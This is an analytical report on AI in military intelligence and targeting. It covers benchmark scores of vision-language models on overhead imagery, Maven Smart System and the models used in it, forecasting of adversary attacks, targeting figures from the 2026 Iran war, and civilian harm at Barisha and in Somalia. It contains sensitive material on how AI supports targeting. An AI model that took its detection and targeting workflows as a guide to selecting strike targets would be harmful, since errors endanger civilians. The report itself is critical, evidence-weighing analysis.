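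CSIS lists several such tools that Palantir offers in the system. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's data. Another tool helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies, which is a notoriously slow process. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps.

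In these examples the language model works from detections rather than the image, so it has no way to correct a crane mislabelled as a "launcher". If it received the 1,089 detections from the earlier example, only 90 of which are actually launchers, a summary reporting "more than 1,000 launchers" would match the list but overstate the real number by a factor of about twelve. The summary would also omit any launcher that scored just below the detector's threshold.

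A vision-language model takes in both an image and a question about it, so it can describe things that no detector has labels for, such as a yard that looks half-abandoned. Ramirez and colleagues adapted one to radar images of military vehicles and connected it to a store of labelled examples. For each new image, the software retrieved similar examples, and the model used them to name the vehicle and estimate its weight, size and armament. They also found that such models can overfit or produce details with no basis in the image.

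### How well do these models read overhead images?

*SQuID* (Massih, Cosatto and Min, 2026) tested 15 systems on 2,000 questions about 587 overhead images. A typical question asked how many buildings larger than 0.01 hectares stood within 100 m of water. A count was marked correct if it was within about a fifth of the right number, or within one for small numbers. GPT-5, the best model that answered directly from the image, got 28.1% of all questions right, including 36.5% of counts and 10.8% of questions that combined several conditions.

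GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it might have done better with more. The questions were also hard for people. On a subset of 50 questions, individual annotators agreed with their group's consensus 62.6% of the time, while the systems scored between 12% and 46%.

Massih and colleagues also tried a design in which the language model never receives the image. It reads the question and writes a short program. A separate vision model outlines the buildings and the water, and the program measures the distances between them. This raised the score to 42.0%. The team had correct outlines for 1,950 of the questions, and running the same programs on those outlines raised accuracy from 42.2% to 82.6%. Most of the wrong answers had therefore come from sound calculations on bad outlines, and an analyst who checked only the reasoning would not have caught them.

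Training on overhead images helps with some tasks. In the same test, a small general model's score rose from 16.1% to 40.7% after training on 75,687 similar questions, though it still got only 13.2% of the hardest questions right. Models specialised in overhead images did no better than GPT-5. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that specialised models often beat larger general ones at reasoning about space and change. The tests cover different tasks, and a model may reason well about how an area is developing but be unable to measure it. *USAI-Quant* (2026) notes that current models often answer questions about quantity by recognising what is in the image, without reliable arithmetic.

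Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RRS-10K*, come closest to military use. Their team, led from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested 43 vision-language models on questions about 10,738 overhead images of military sites such as airfields, ports and launch sites. Most questions were multiple choice. Selected results, in percent:

| Task | Best of 43 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash |
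|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a change between images | 94.4 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Relative position of two objects | 93.4 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| Infer what a site is used for | 66.7 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 66.7 |
| Count objects | 63.5 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| Draw a box around a described object | 49.9 | 49.9 | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| Civilian, military or dual-use? | 96.8 | 30.3 | 49.9 | 87.4 |

The models were good at comparisons and relative position, and much worse at counting, locating and judging a site's purpose. Gemini-3-Flash scored exactly zero for drawing boxes, but it did well on other tasks, so the zero looks like a mismatch in coordinate format.

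The last row probably measures very little, although it seems the most relevant to targeting. Phi-3-Vision got the top score, but it is a small model that got only 26.7% when asked what a site was used for. All the images show military scenes, so a model that answered "military" every time would probably do very well. The test cannot show whether a model would recognise a school in a former barracks.

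GPT-5.4's lead in drawing boxes also needs a caveat, because Lai and colleagues had used the same model to write the descriptions of the objects it was asked to find. Another model drew the first boxes, which people then corrected. Newer models than those in either test are now available and may well score higher.

### Claude and its replacements

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. It then powered the Maven Smart System's language functions, including during the US war against Iran that began in February 2026. Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that simplified the operator's work and coordinated other models, without directly recommending targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*,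 writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. McNamee, citing Washington Post sources, also mentions target prioritisation, but attributes it to Maven, in which Claude was embedded.

These accounts differ less than they first appear to, because a user who asks for the ten most important radar stations and receives a ranked list has been given a recommendation, however the software labels it. The accounts do not establish how much of the ranking came from the language model and how much from older parts of the system.

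The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute early in 2026, in which the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, report that a Marine Corps colonel said in March that the service would not use Claude in Maven. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago".

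Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). People who build applications on the system choose which model to use. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Michael told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither gave accuracy figures, and both had reasons to present the change as a success. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own characteristic ways, so what users learned about Claude's mistakes may not help them spot those of its successors.

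### When sources share an origin

A second sensor corrects an error when it can disagree with the first and someone acts on the disagreement. An inflatable tank may look real in a photograph but show no engine heat in an infrared image. An analyst can ask why the two results differ if the software shows them separately, but not if it averages them into one score.

In the launcher example, a second sensor raised precision to 89% because its errors were independent of the first's. If 100 of the 999 false detections were decoys good enough to fool both sensors, the second test would pass about 81 real launchers, the 100 decoys and about 9 other objects. Precision would then be only 43%, even though each sensor would be as accurate as before when tested on its own.

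Written sources can seem to confirm each other when they all repeat a single observation, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting. Suppose an analyst looks at a compound and records it as a barracks. A planner copies the entry into a target folder, and the map displays it as a military symbol. When someone asks a language model about the compound, it finds all three records, and its answer presents them as several sources that agree. The original observation may be many years old by then.

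Apparent agreement between copies of the same label can be misleading. Suppose a building looks equally likely to be a barracks or a school, and the database labels 95% of barracks as military but also 5% of schools. A military label then makes a barracks 19 times as likely as a school, so the probability that the building is a school falls to 5%. Someone who treated three copies of the label as independent would cube 19 to get odds of 6,859 to 1, and put the probability of a school at about 0.015%. The correct probability is still 5%, or higher if the label is old.

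Two databases can contain the same error even if neither copies the other. In the planning process Defense One describes, the same intelligence directorate builds both the list of possible targets and the no-strike lists. If nobody there notices that a barracks has become a school, the building stays on the target list and is never added to a no-strike list, so checking the lists against each other finds no conflict. At Minab, US officers created strike coordinates from outdated data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

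New images do not always show that a barracks has been converted into a school, because the building may look the same from above. Camera and radar images can match on the building's shape without showing who is inside. Evidence of its current use has to come from something that would differ between a barracks and a school, such as children arriving in the morning or a school's website.

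## Can AI predict what an adversary will do next?

Military officials use the word "prediction" for three different tasks: estimating where a moving object will be, flagging activity that is unusual for a place, and forecasting an attack. Software can estimate a merchant ship's position fairly well up to an hour or two ahead, and it can flag unusual activity at thousands of sites. There is little public evidence that it can forecast attacks from imagery.

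The tasks require different data. Estimating an object's position requires a recent track of it. Flagging unusual activity requires a long record of normal activity. Forecasting an attack requires records of many past attacks and of what happened before each one, which armed forces seldom have.

### Where a moving object will be

The simplest way to predict a ship's path is to assume that it will hold its present speed and heading. Schiøtz, Hage and colleagues (2026), in *CRHT*, compared this method with two neural networks, using three months of position broadcasts from cargo ships and tankers in Danish waters. Their own network used a little over five hours of a ship's track to forecast the next hour. They then fed that forecast back in to predict a second hour.

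| Method | Average error after 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 3.6 km | 8.9 km |
| Older neural network | 2.4 km | 5.4 km |
| The team's network | 2.1 km | 5.9 km |

A circle whose radius is the average error of the team's network covers about 13 square kilometres after one hour and 107 after two. An aircraft searching for the ship would have eight times as much sea to cover after two hours as after one, and the ship could still be outside the circle.

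Turns cause the worst errors. One ship sailed almost straight along the south of Sweden and then turned north around the island of Bornholm. The team's network forecast the turn, while the other two methods predicted a course that ran into the island. In another case all three were wrong. The older network forecast a plausible turn east, but the ship went west.

The older network's developers had generated 16 forecasts and scored only the one closest to what actually happened. Schiøtz and colleagues rejected this method because nobody at sea knows in advance which of the 16 is best.

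Precise forecasts become unreliable much sooner. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) found that three models kept their error reliably below 20 m for only about 2.5 to 3.5 minutes. Merchant ships are also easy to predict, since they broadcast their positions and mostly follow shipping lanes. A missile launcher's crew does neither, and satellites may photograph the launcher only once in several hours.

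### Unusual activity as a warning

A change in a site's pattern of life is a warning of attack only if such changes are more common before attacks than at other times.

Kurtenbach looked for such a link in the orbits of 2,544 Russian space objects before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. He trained a separate model of each object's normal behaviour on four years of data ending on 23 August 2021. The models flagged 3.01% of observations as anomalous in the six months before the invasion, compared with 0.19% in the six months before that.

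This is weaker evidence of a warning than it looks, because the quieter six months were part of the training data, and such models reconstruct data they trained on better than new data. The monthly count jumped from 671 flags in August to 4,297 in September, just after the training data ended. One of the objects that stood out before the invasion was a small educational satellite built by a Russian university. Over the two years after the invasion, the rate climbed to 27.83%. Kurtenbach attributes the rise to wartime operations, but models going steadily out of date could also explain it. A fairer test would train the same models on data up to August of a peaceful year and check whether the flags also jump that September.

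NGA has wanted this kind of warning from Maven since at least 2025. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the threat his analysts might miss kept him awake, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). Maven mostly searched for specified objects, and Whitworth wanted it to flag anomalies as well, such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that was suddenly very busy or idle. He said this would take new models that could in some way reason about what they detect. He also said analysts would still look for corroboration before briefing a commander or the president.

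Defense One described the results so far as limited. The article gives no count of correct, false or missed warnings. Its only performance figure, an 80% cut in the delay before Maven detects an object, measures speed. A second NGA programme, ASPEN, began in 2023 and aims to learn an adversary's habits well enough to warn of a missile launch before it happens ("left of launch"). NGA reports no results for this.

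Officials described Maven more modestly a year later. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, Whitworth's successor, told Congress in April 2026 that analysts use its computer vision to detect objects automatically and sort through imagery quickly. *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026) does not mention prediction by Maven. In May she said that AI handles volume, speed and pattern recognition, while people have to ask "What does this actually mean?", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). SpaceNews reported that NGA analysts increasingly rely on AI agents to flag unusual activity. NGA's public statements support the claim that AI flags activity for analysts, but not that it forecasts what an adversary will do, though the agency may have classified forecasting tools.

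### Raven Sentry

The best-documented military tool for forecasting attacks is Raven Sentry, which US forces used in Afghanistan until they left in 2021. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in the country, described it in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the Army War College journal Parameters. As troops withdrew and the headquarters lost analysts and sensors, a small team of officers developed the tool with outside engineers to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres.

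Raven Sentry drew on unclassified sources, including commercial satellite imagery, news, social media, weather and records of past attacks. Some of its patterns were simple. Attacks were more likely in mild, dry weather and on dark nights, and some took place where insurgents had attacked Soviet forces in the 1980s. Because imagery was only one of several inputs, the tool's record cannot show how much imagery added.

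Spahr reports that the tool was about 70% accurate by October 2020. He judged that it performed similarly to human analysts, but much faster. When it gave an attack its highest probability, 80 to 90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time, so those probabilities were somewhat too high. The 70% figure measures precision, so it does not show how many attacks came without a warning. It also does not show how much the tool improved on obvious predictions, because a forecaster who names the most frequently attacked districts every week will often be right.

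Spahr treats the tool as an aid to analysts, who still had to judge how much weight to give each warning. His article is an insider's account, not a controlled trial, and the withdrawal ended the project before anyone could test it over several years. The tool's models are also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what a tool built today could do.

### Tests of forecasting from imagery

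Vidal, Corbineau and Ceillier (2022), in *Case-based reasoning for rare events prediction on strategic sites*, tried something closer to forecasting from imagery alone. They used counts of vessels and vehicles in satellite images to try to forecast submarine movements at a naval base and rocket launches at two space bases. They worked at Preligens, a French company, with funding from France's defence procurement agency.

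The method compares the site now with the same site on other dates. It picks the K most similar cases and averages what happened after them:

y = Σ wᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2σ²)

Here pᵢ is 1 if the event followed case i and 0 if it did not, dᵢ measures how much that case differs from the present one, and σ sets how quickly a case loses influence as the difference grows. Suppose three cases differ from the present one by σ, 2σ and 3σ, and a launch followed only the closest. Their weights are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, so the forecast is about 0.8. An analyst can open the images of the closest case and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

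The table gives the results, with those of a version that picked its comparison cases at random.

| Forecast | Images | Events caught | Caught with random cases | Quiet periods right | Right with random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine arrives within 4 days | 33 | 3 of 3 | 2.5 of 3 | 7 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 |
| Submarine leaves within 5 days | 33 | 6 of 6 | 3.7 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 4.7 of 8 |
| Launch within 4 days, base 1 | 8 | 5 of 5 | 4.0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.7 of 3 |
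| Launch within 5 days, base 2 | 14 | 6 of 6 | 2.9 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 7.0 of 8 |

The method caught every event, but the random version did almost as well on submarine arrivals. The team removed inputs one at a time and found that the arrival forecast depended mainly on the number of vehicles parked in another part of the base with a different purpose. They concluded that this was probably a "lucky correlation". The launch forecasts had a better basis, since vehicle numbers rose sharply before launches, but the team acknowledged that a person could see this too.

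Two choices also made the test easier than real forecasting. Vidal and colleagues compared each date with later cases as well as earlier ones, because they had so few images. They tried several settings and kept the ones that predicted best. An analyst working in real time has no later cases and must choose the settings before knowing the answer.

Larger civilian studies have used satellite data to forecast violence over wide areas. *Conflict Forecasting using Remote Sensing Data* (Racek, Thurner and colleagues, 2023) found that freely available satellite-derived data made forecasts of fighting in Syria more accurate, particularly of where it would begin. *Spatiotemporal Prediction of Conflict Fatality Risk Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) used images of Nigeria from one year to forecast which conflict events would be deadly in the next. Given one deadly and one non-deadly event,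 its models would rank the deadly one higher more than 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate when the geography of the conflict changed. The models assumed that an event would occur and estimated only whether it would kill someone. At 30 m per pixel, the images could show farmland and towns but not vehicles, so the models were recognising dangerous kinds of places rather than preparations for an attack.

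More recent work has mostly addressed neighbouring problems. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) detects burned areas in satellite images soon after attacks, which helps to document the attacks but comes too late to warn anyone. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) does forecast deaths in conflict, but from the pattern of earlier deaths. It forecasts six months ahead, on the reasoning that three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve is probably beyond what anyone can forecast reliably. That suits an aid agency planning its year, but not a base commander who needs to know what will happen tonight.

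### How to score a warning

Ordinary accuracy is a bad measure of warnings because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 districts suffer 52 attacks in a year, never more than one per district in a week. There are 5,200 district-weeks, and a forecaster who always says "no attack" is right in 99% of them. A tool that issues 100 warnings and correctly predicts 26 of the attacks is more useful, but it is right in only 98.1%.

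A better test compares how well the tool and simple forecasting methods predict actual attacks. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, included a benchmark that always forecasts zero deaths, one that repeats the last observed number, and one that draws on the past 12 months in the same country. A complicated model that is no more accurate than repeating last month's number adds little. The contest's organisers also fixed the place and period of each forecast in advance. This matters just as much, because it is far easier to forecast an attack somewhere in a province during a given month than an attack on a particular building on a particular day.

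Acting on a warning makes it harder to judge whether the warning was right. Suppose troops reinforce every district the tool names, and this deters half of the 26 attacks that would otherwise have followed its 100 warnings. Only 13 warnings then come true, so preventing attacks has lowered the tool's measured precision from 26% to 13%. The other 87 warnings include 13 prevented attacks and 74 false alarms, but nobody can tell which is which, so the tool's supporters and critics can each cite all 87 as evidence for their view.

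Testers could avoid this by running the tool in secret and comparing its warnings with events, but few commanders would withhold a warning that might save lives. They could instead run it on past data, giving it only what was available on each date. Or they could score predictions that the response to a warning is less likely to affect, such as whether the next image of the site will show fuel trucks and loaded launchers.

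### What imagery cannot show

Even with better scoring, there would still be few wars to learn from. Kurtenbach's study covers a single invasion, and more satellite observations would not change that. Rare events also lead to many false alarms, as in the missile-launcher example.

Adversaries also change their behaviour to avoid being predicted. If a launch crew learns that a full car park gives it away, it can bring its staff by bus, or fill the car park every week so that a full one no longer indicates a launch. Spahr expects enemies to learn to trick AI systems and corrupt their data, much as earlier insurgents learned to hide from aircraft. Forecasting a tanker's movements does not involve this problem, because the captain has no reason to make the forecast fail.

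Imagery is also better at showing what a force could do than what its leaders intend. Satellites showed Russian troops gathering around Ukraine in late 2021, but governments still disagreed about whether they would invade. The same tanks and field hospitals can be used for an exercise, a threat or an invasion, and the leader may not have decided which. More imagery usually won't settle the question, though intercepted orders or a human source may.

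### Using a forecast to aim cameras

A forecast that is too weak to justify a strike or an evacuation may still be good enough for deciding where to point a satellite. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are preparing an attack, and analysts can examine 50 sites a day. If they choose sites at random, they will find one of the 10 every two days on average. If a model's top 50 sites include 5 of the 10, they will find 5 on the first day, even though the other 45 suggestions are wrong. Each wrong suggestion uses up one image and some of an analyst's time.

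NGA is already moving toward this use. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described a "predictive and time-sensitive approach to collection", in which analysts and the staff who direct satellites work together around the clock. The agency plans a service that would continuously offer those staff options as events change. This use also makes predictions easier to score, because photographing a site from orbit rarely changes what happens there, and the picture soon shows whether the suggestion was good.

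If analysts examine only the sites the model suggests, the rest may no longer be photographed. In the example, the other 5 sites preparing an attack are among the 950 that the model ranked lower, so analysts would never find them. The next model, trained on the new images, would then favour the same places. Analysts can guard against this by using a few of their 50 daily checks on sites chosen at random, which would also let them estimate how much the model misses.

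## Where has AI made military analysis and decisions faster or better?

AI has made several steps in military analysis much faster and lets analysts cover more imagery. There is far less public evidence that it has made their conclusions more accurate or improved operations. Officials often don't separate these claims, so it helps to sort their figures into measures of speed, volume, accuracy and operational outcome. An improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in another. For example, a targeting staff that handles twice as many targets at the same error rate will strike twice as many wrong buildings.

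### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

The most striking claim of efficiency comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters at Fort Bragg that deploys at short notice. The corps helped develop the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning units to fire on them. The exercises began with basic simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets.

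*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell dealt with targets that might soon move, and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the help of more than 2,000 staff.

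The comparison is too loose to establish the hundredfold gain in productivity it suggests. Probasco makes it in a short passage, with no figures for targets per hour, time per target or mistakes, so it is unclear in what respect the two cells were equal. She studied how the Army built the software rather than how well it worked. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

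The two headcounts also cover different groups. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the earlier cell. A fair count would add the people who built the software. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build it. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who hid and moved.

A large saving is still believable because, without the software, soldiers had to collect data, match targets with weapons and pass requests up for approval by hand, risking an error each time they copied something. The exercises also helped improve the models. When soldiers noticed that changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they could work on it with the developers, who revised the system in 90-day cycles.

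Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the 20-person team had matched and even exceeded the 2003 cell. He added that in a recent exercise one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. C4ISRNET reports that a "target pass" in the corps's exercises now takes less than a minute. These accounts cover speed and staffing, but none reports accuracy, which an exercise could also measure because its organisers know where they put the practice targets.

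### Covering more imagery

Whitworth has also said that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more sensor imagery in a year than before, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. NGA expects data to triple over a decade, or grow about 12 percent a year, so one gain of 40 percent would offset about three years of growth.

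That is a useful gain if the same number of analysts achieved it, but the figure doesn't show whether they did or how closely they examined the images. If a model searches an image and an analyst checks only what it flags, the agency may count the image as covered even though the model missed a launcher. A count of real objects that analysts found only because of the model would be better evidence that intelligence improved.

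### The first days of the Iran war

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS credits the Maven Smart System with helping to strike them and calls the number "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system existed.

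If so, US forces could previously have struck only about 100 targets in a day. CSIS gives no source for that baseline. A fair comparison would also need similar numbers of aircraft and missiles in both cases, because faster staff work doesn't let forces strike more targets than they have weapons for.

Many of the first day's targets probably came from plans made before the war. In the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine said the operation resulted from months and in some cases years of planning "against this particular target set", and that strikes had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets".

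The pace of the campaign fits that explanation. Later totals come from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The daily rates below are rough because several totals are minimums.

| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Targets per day in the period |
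|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Day 2 | more than 1,250 | about 250 |
| Days 3–4 | more than 2,000 | about 375 |
| Days 5–13 | about 6,000 | about 440 |
| Days 14–38 | about 13,000 | about 280 |

On the second day, the rate fell to about a quarter of the first day's. If software had been producing 1,000 targets a day, staff would not have run short of them so soon. But surprise and missiles already in position could also explain a heavy first day, so the pattern is only suggestive.

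AI could still have played a role in a target list planned in advance. Central Command, which ran the campaign, was already using the Maven Smart System in 2024, and its staff could have used it to prepare or check the list, or to assign weapons to the targets. The software may also have mattered more later, when staff had to work through some 12,000 further targets in 37 days. The public figures don't separate targets that a model detected from those that analysts had listed years earlier.

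Officials have also claimed large gains in speed. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". The statement also says the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably refer to different steps. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the narrower claim that AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, and said people would always make the final decision to shoot.

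AI could plausibly search thousands of intelligence reports in seconds, but this would shorten the whole process only by the time the search used to take. If a target needs ten hours of work, four of them spent searching, cutting the search to a few seconds leaves about six hours. The Pentagon could accurately claim that the entire process takes seconds only if it had also shortened or dropped the other steps, including target vetting.

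The totals count targets struck, whether or not they were the right ones, and the first day's strikes included the one on the school in Minab.

### How widely the Maven Smart System is used

Every US combatant command uses the system. CSIS puts the number of users in May 2025 at more than 20,000. Stanley told Congress a year later that there were over 50,000, and the count had passed 100,000 by September 2026. Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS used that claim to estimate a current total of about 80,000, well above Stanley's figure, so either growth was slower for a time or the company and the Pentagon count users differently.

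The war increased use sharply. Classified use rose by 89 percent month to month and unclassified use by 38 percent, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The peak daily amount of text that language models processed grew about 45-fold, at one point reaching about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The Marine Corps' Maven licence used to cover only certain commands, on one secret network. Since 1 October 2026, all Marine commands, including the reserves, can use the system on any network they have access to. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so Marines who file them become users whether or not AI improves the reports.

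These numbers show adoption, which is weak evidence of benefit. The benefit may also vary between headquarters. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that its command-and-control tools had moved beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon official did not say whether every combatant command could use the latest tools. Stanley nevertheless told Congress that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users.

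### Uses where mistakes cost less

Much military work needs speed but doesn't end in a strike. Stanley's office helped European Command build a shared registry to coordinate weapons, training and logistics for Ukraine. The office also connected logistics and personnel data during the Iran war. If software misreads a stock list, a unit may receive the wrong spare part, which is an expensive but usually fixable mistake.

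In some uses of imagery, a fast model helps even when many of its detections are wrong. Suppose an earthquake hits a city, and within an hour a model flags 500 buildings as collapsed, 200 of them wrongly. Rescuers lose some time when they reach a standing building, but they are still better off than if they had waited two days for analysts to examine every street. Missing a collapsed building is far worse than a false alarm because people may be trapped inside, so rescuers should set a low confidence threshold and accept more false alarms.

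Ship tracking can tolerate errors for a similar reason. If a forecast sends a patrol aircraft to an empty patch of sea, the crew wastes fuel and a few hours but sees at once that the forecast was wrong. The same forecast becomes dangerous if someone uses it to aim a missile at a ship too far away to see.

Mistakes in damage assessment are more dangerous in war than after a natural disaster. If analysts wrongly record a missile launcher as destroyed, its crew may fire it the next day. A second strike on a launcher wrongly recorded as intact may hit rescuers helping the wounded. The Maven Smart System passes new imagery to the analysts who make these assessments and can store the results. The public figures on Maven are mostly about targeting, so they do not show how much time it saves in damage assessment or how often it is right.

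### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes what happened next, drawing on Manson's history of Project Maven and Barakat's interviews with the US broadcaster NPR. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The blast tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated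 the strike, but never released the results.

The detection was a success, because the vehicle was there and people had overlooked it. If Barakat's account is right, the error came in the next step, when somebody had to judge whether the men inside were a threat. Without the detection, the car might have driven past unnoticed. If it had been carrying armed men towards the raid, the same detection might have saved American lives. A measure of detection accuracy would count the detection as correct whether or not the men were a threat.

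Manson's book made Maven's part in the strike public nearly seven years later. That delay helps explain why there are so few cases from which to judge outcomes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has also tried to compare outcomes over many strikes. Maven's models arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed. Somalia was a natural place to try them because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi compared the two years before they arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which also appeared in The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

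| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths, and a few especially deadly strikes could produce a difference of that size.

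The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The data therefore provide no evidence that harm per strike fell, but there are too few strikes to establish that it rose or to rule out a modest fall.

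A rival explanation is that US policy changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could raise the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI.

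The timing supports this explanation. The United States began to increase its strikes in April 2017, eight months before the models arrived, according to a UPI report in Space War, *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Another reason for the increase, according to the command's officials, was that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets.

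The increase also means that Airwars' "before" period combines a slower campaign until early 2017 with a more intense one afterwards. Comparing April to December 2017 with the following two years would be better, because it would remove much of the effect of the policy change. But one of those periods would contain only a few dozen strikes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

It is also uncertain whether every strike in the data was American. By February 2020, Airwars had counted 204 attacks since 2007 that the US military acknowledged and 76 more that it had not confirmed, according to The Intercept (2020). Leaving out the unconfirmed strikes could hide covert American ones, but including them risks blaming the United States for attacks by others, according to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online.

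The biggest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If Maven contributed to only a handful of the 153, their total is almost no evidence of its effect, as the investigation acknowledges. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), says there is "no evidence" that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a weaker claim than that it increased harm.

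Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures. Supporters who claim fewer civilian deaths must also account for Maven's purpose, which includes finding more targets and striking them sooner. When the number of strikes rises from 64 to 153, the number of victims per strike has to fall by 58 percent to keep the total the same.

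Repeating the comparison with today's software would be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### Could faster analysis also be safer?

Supporters of these tools have a good case even without the Somalia data. Tired analysts working without AI miss things too. A model can flag something they have missed, as it did at Barisha, and they can reject its false alarms. Stanley has argued that "humans alone make mistakes" and that machines do as well, so the best arrangement is a team in which each checks the other.

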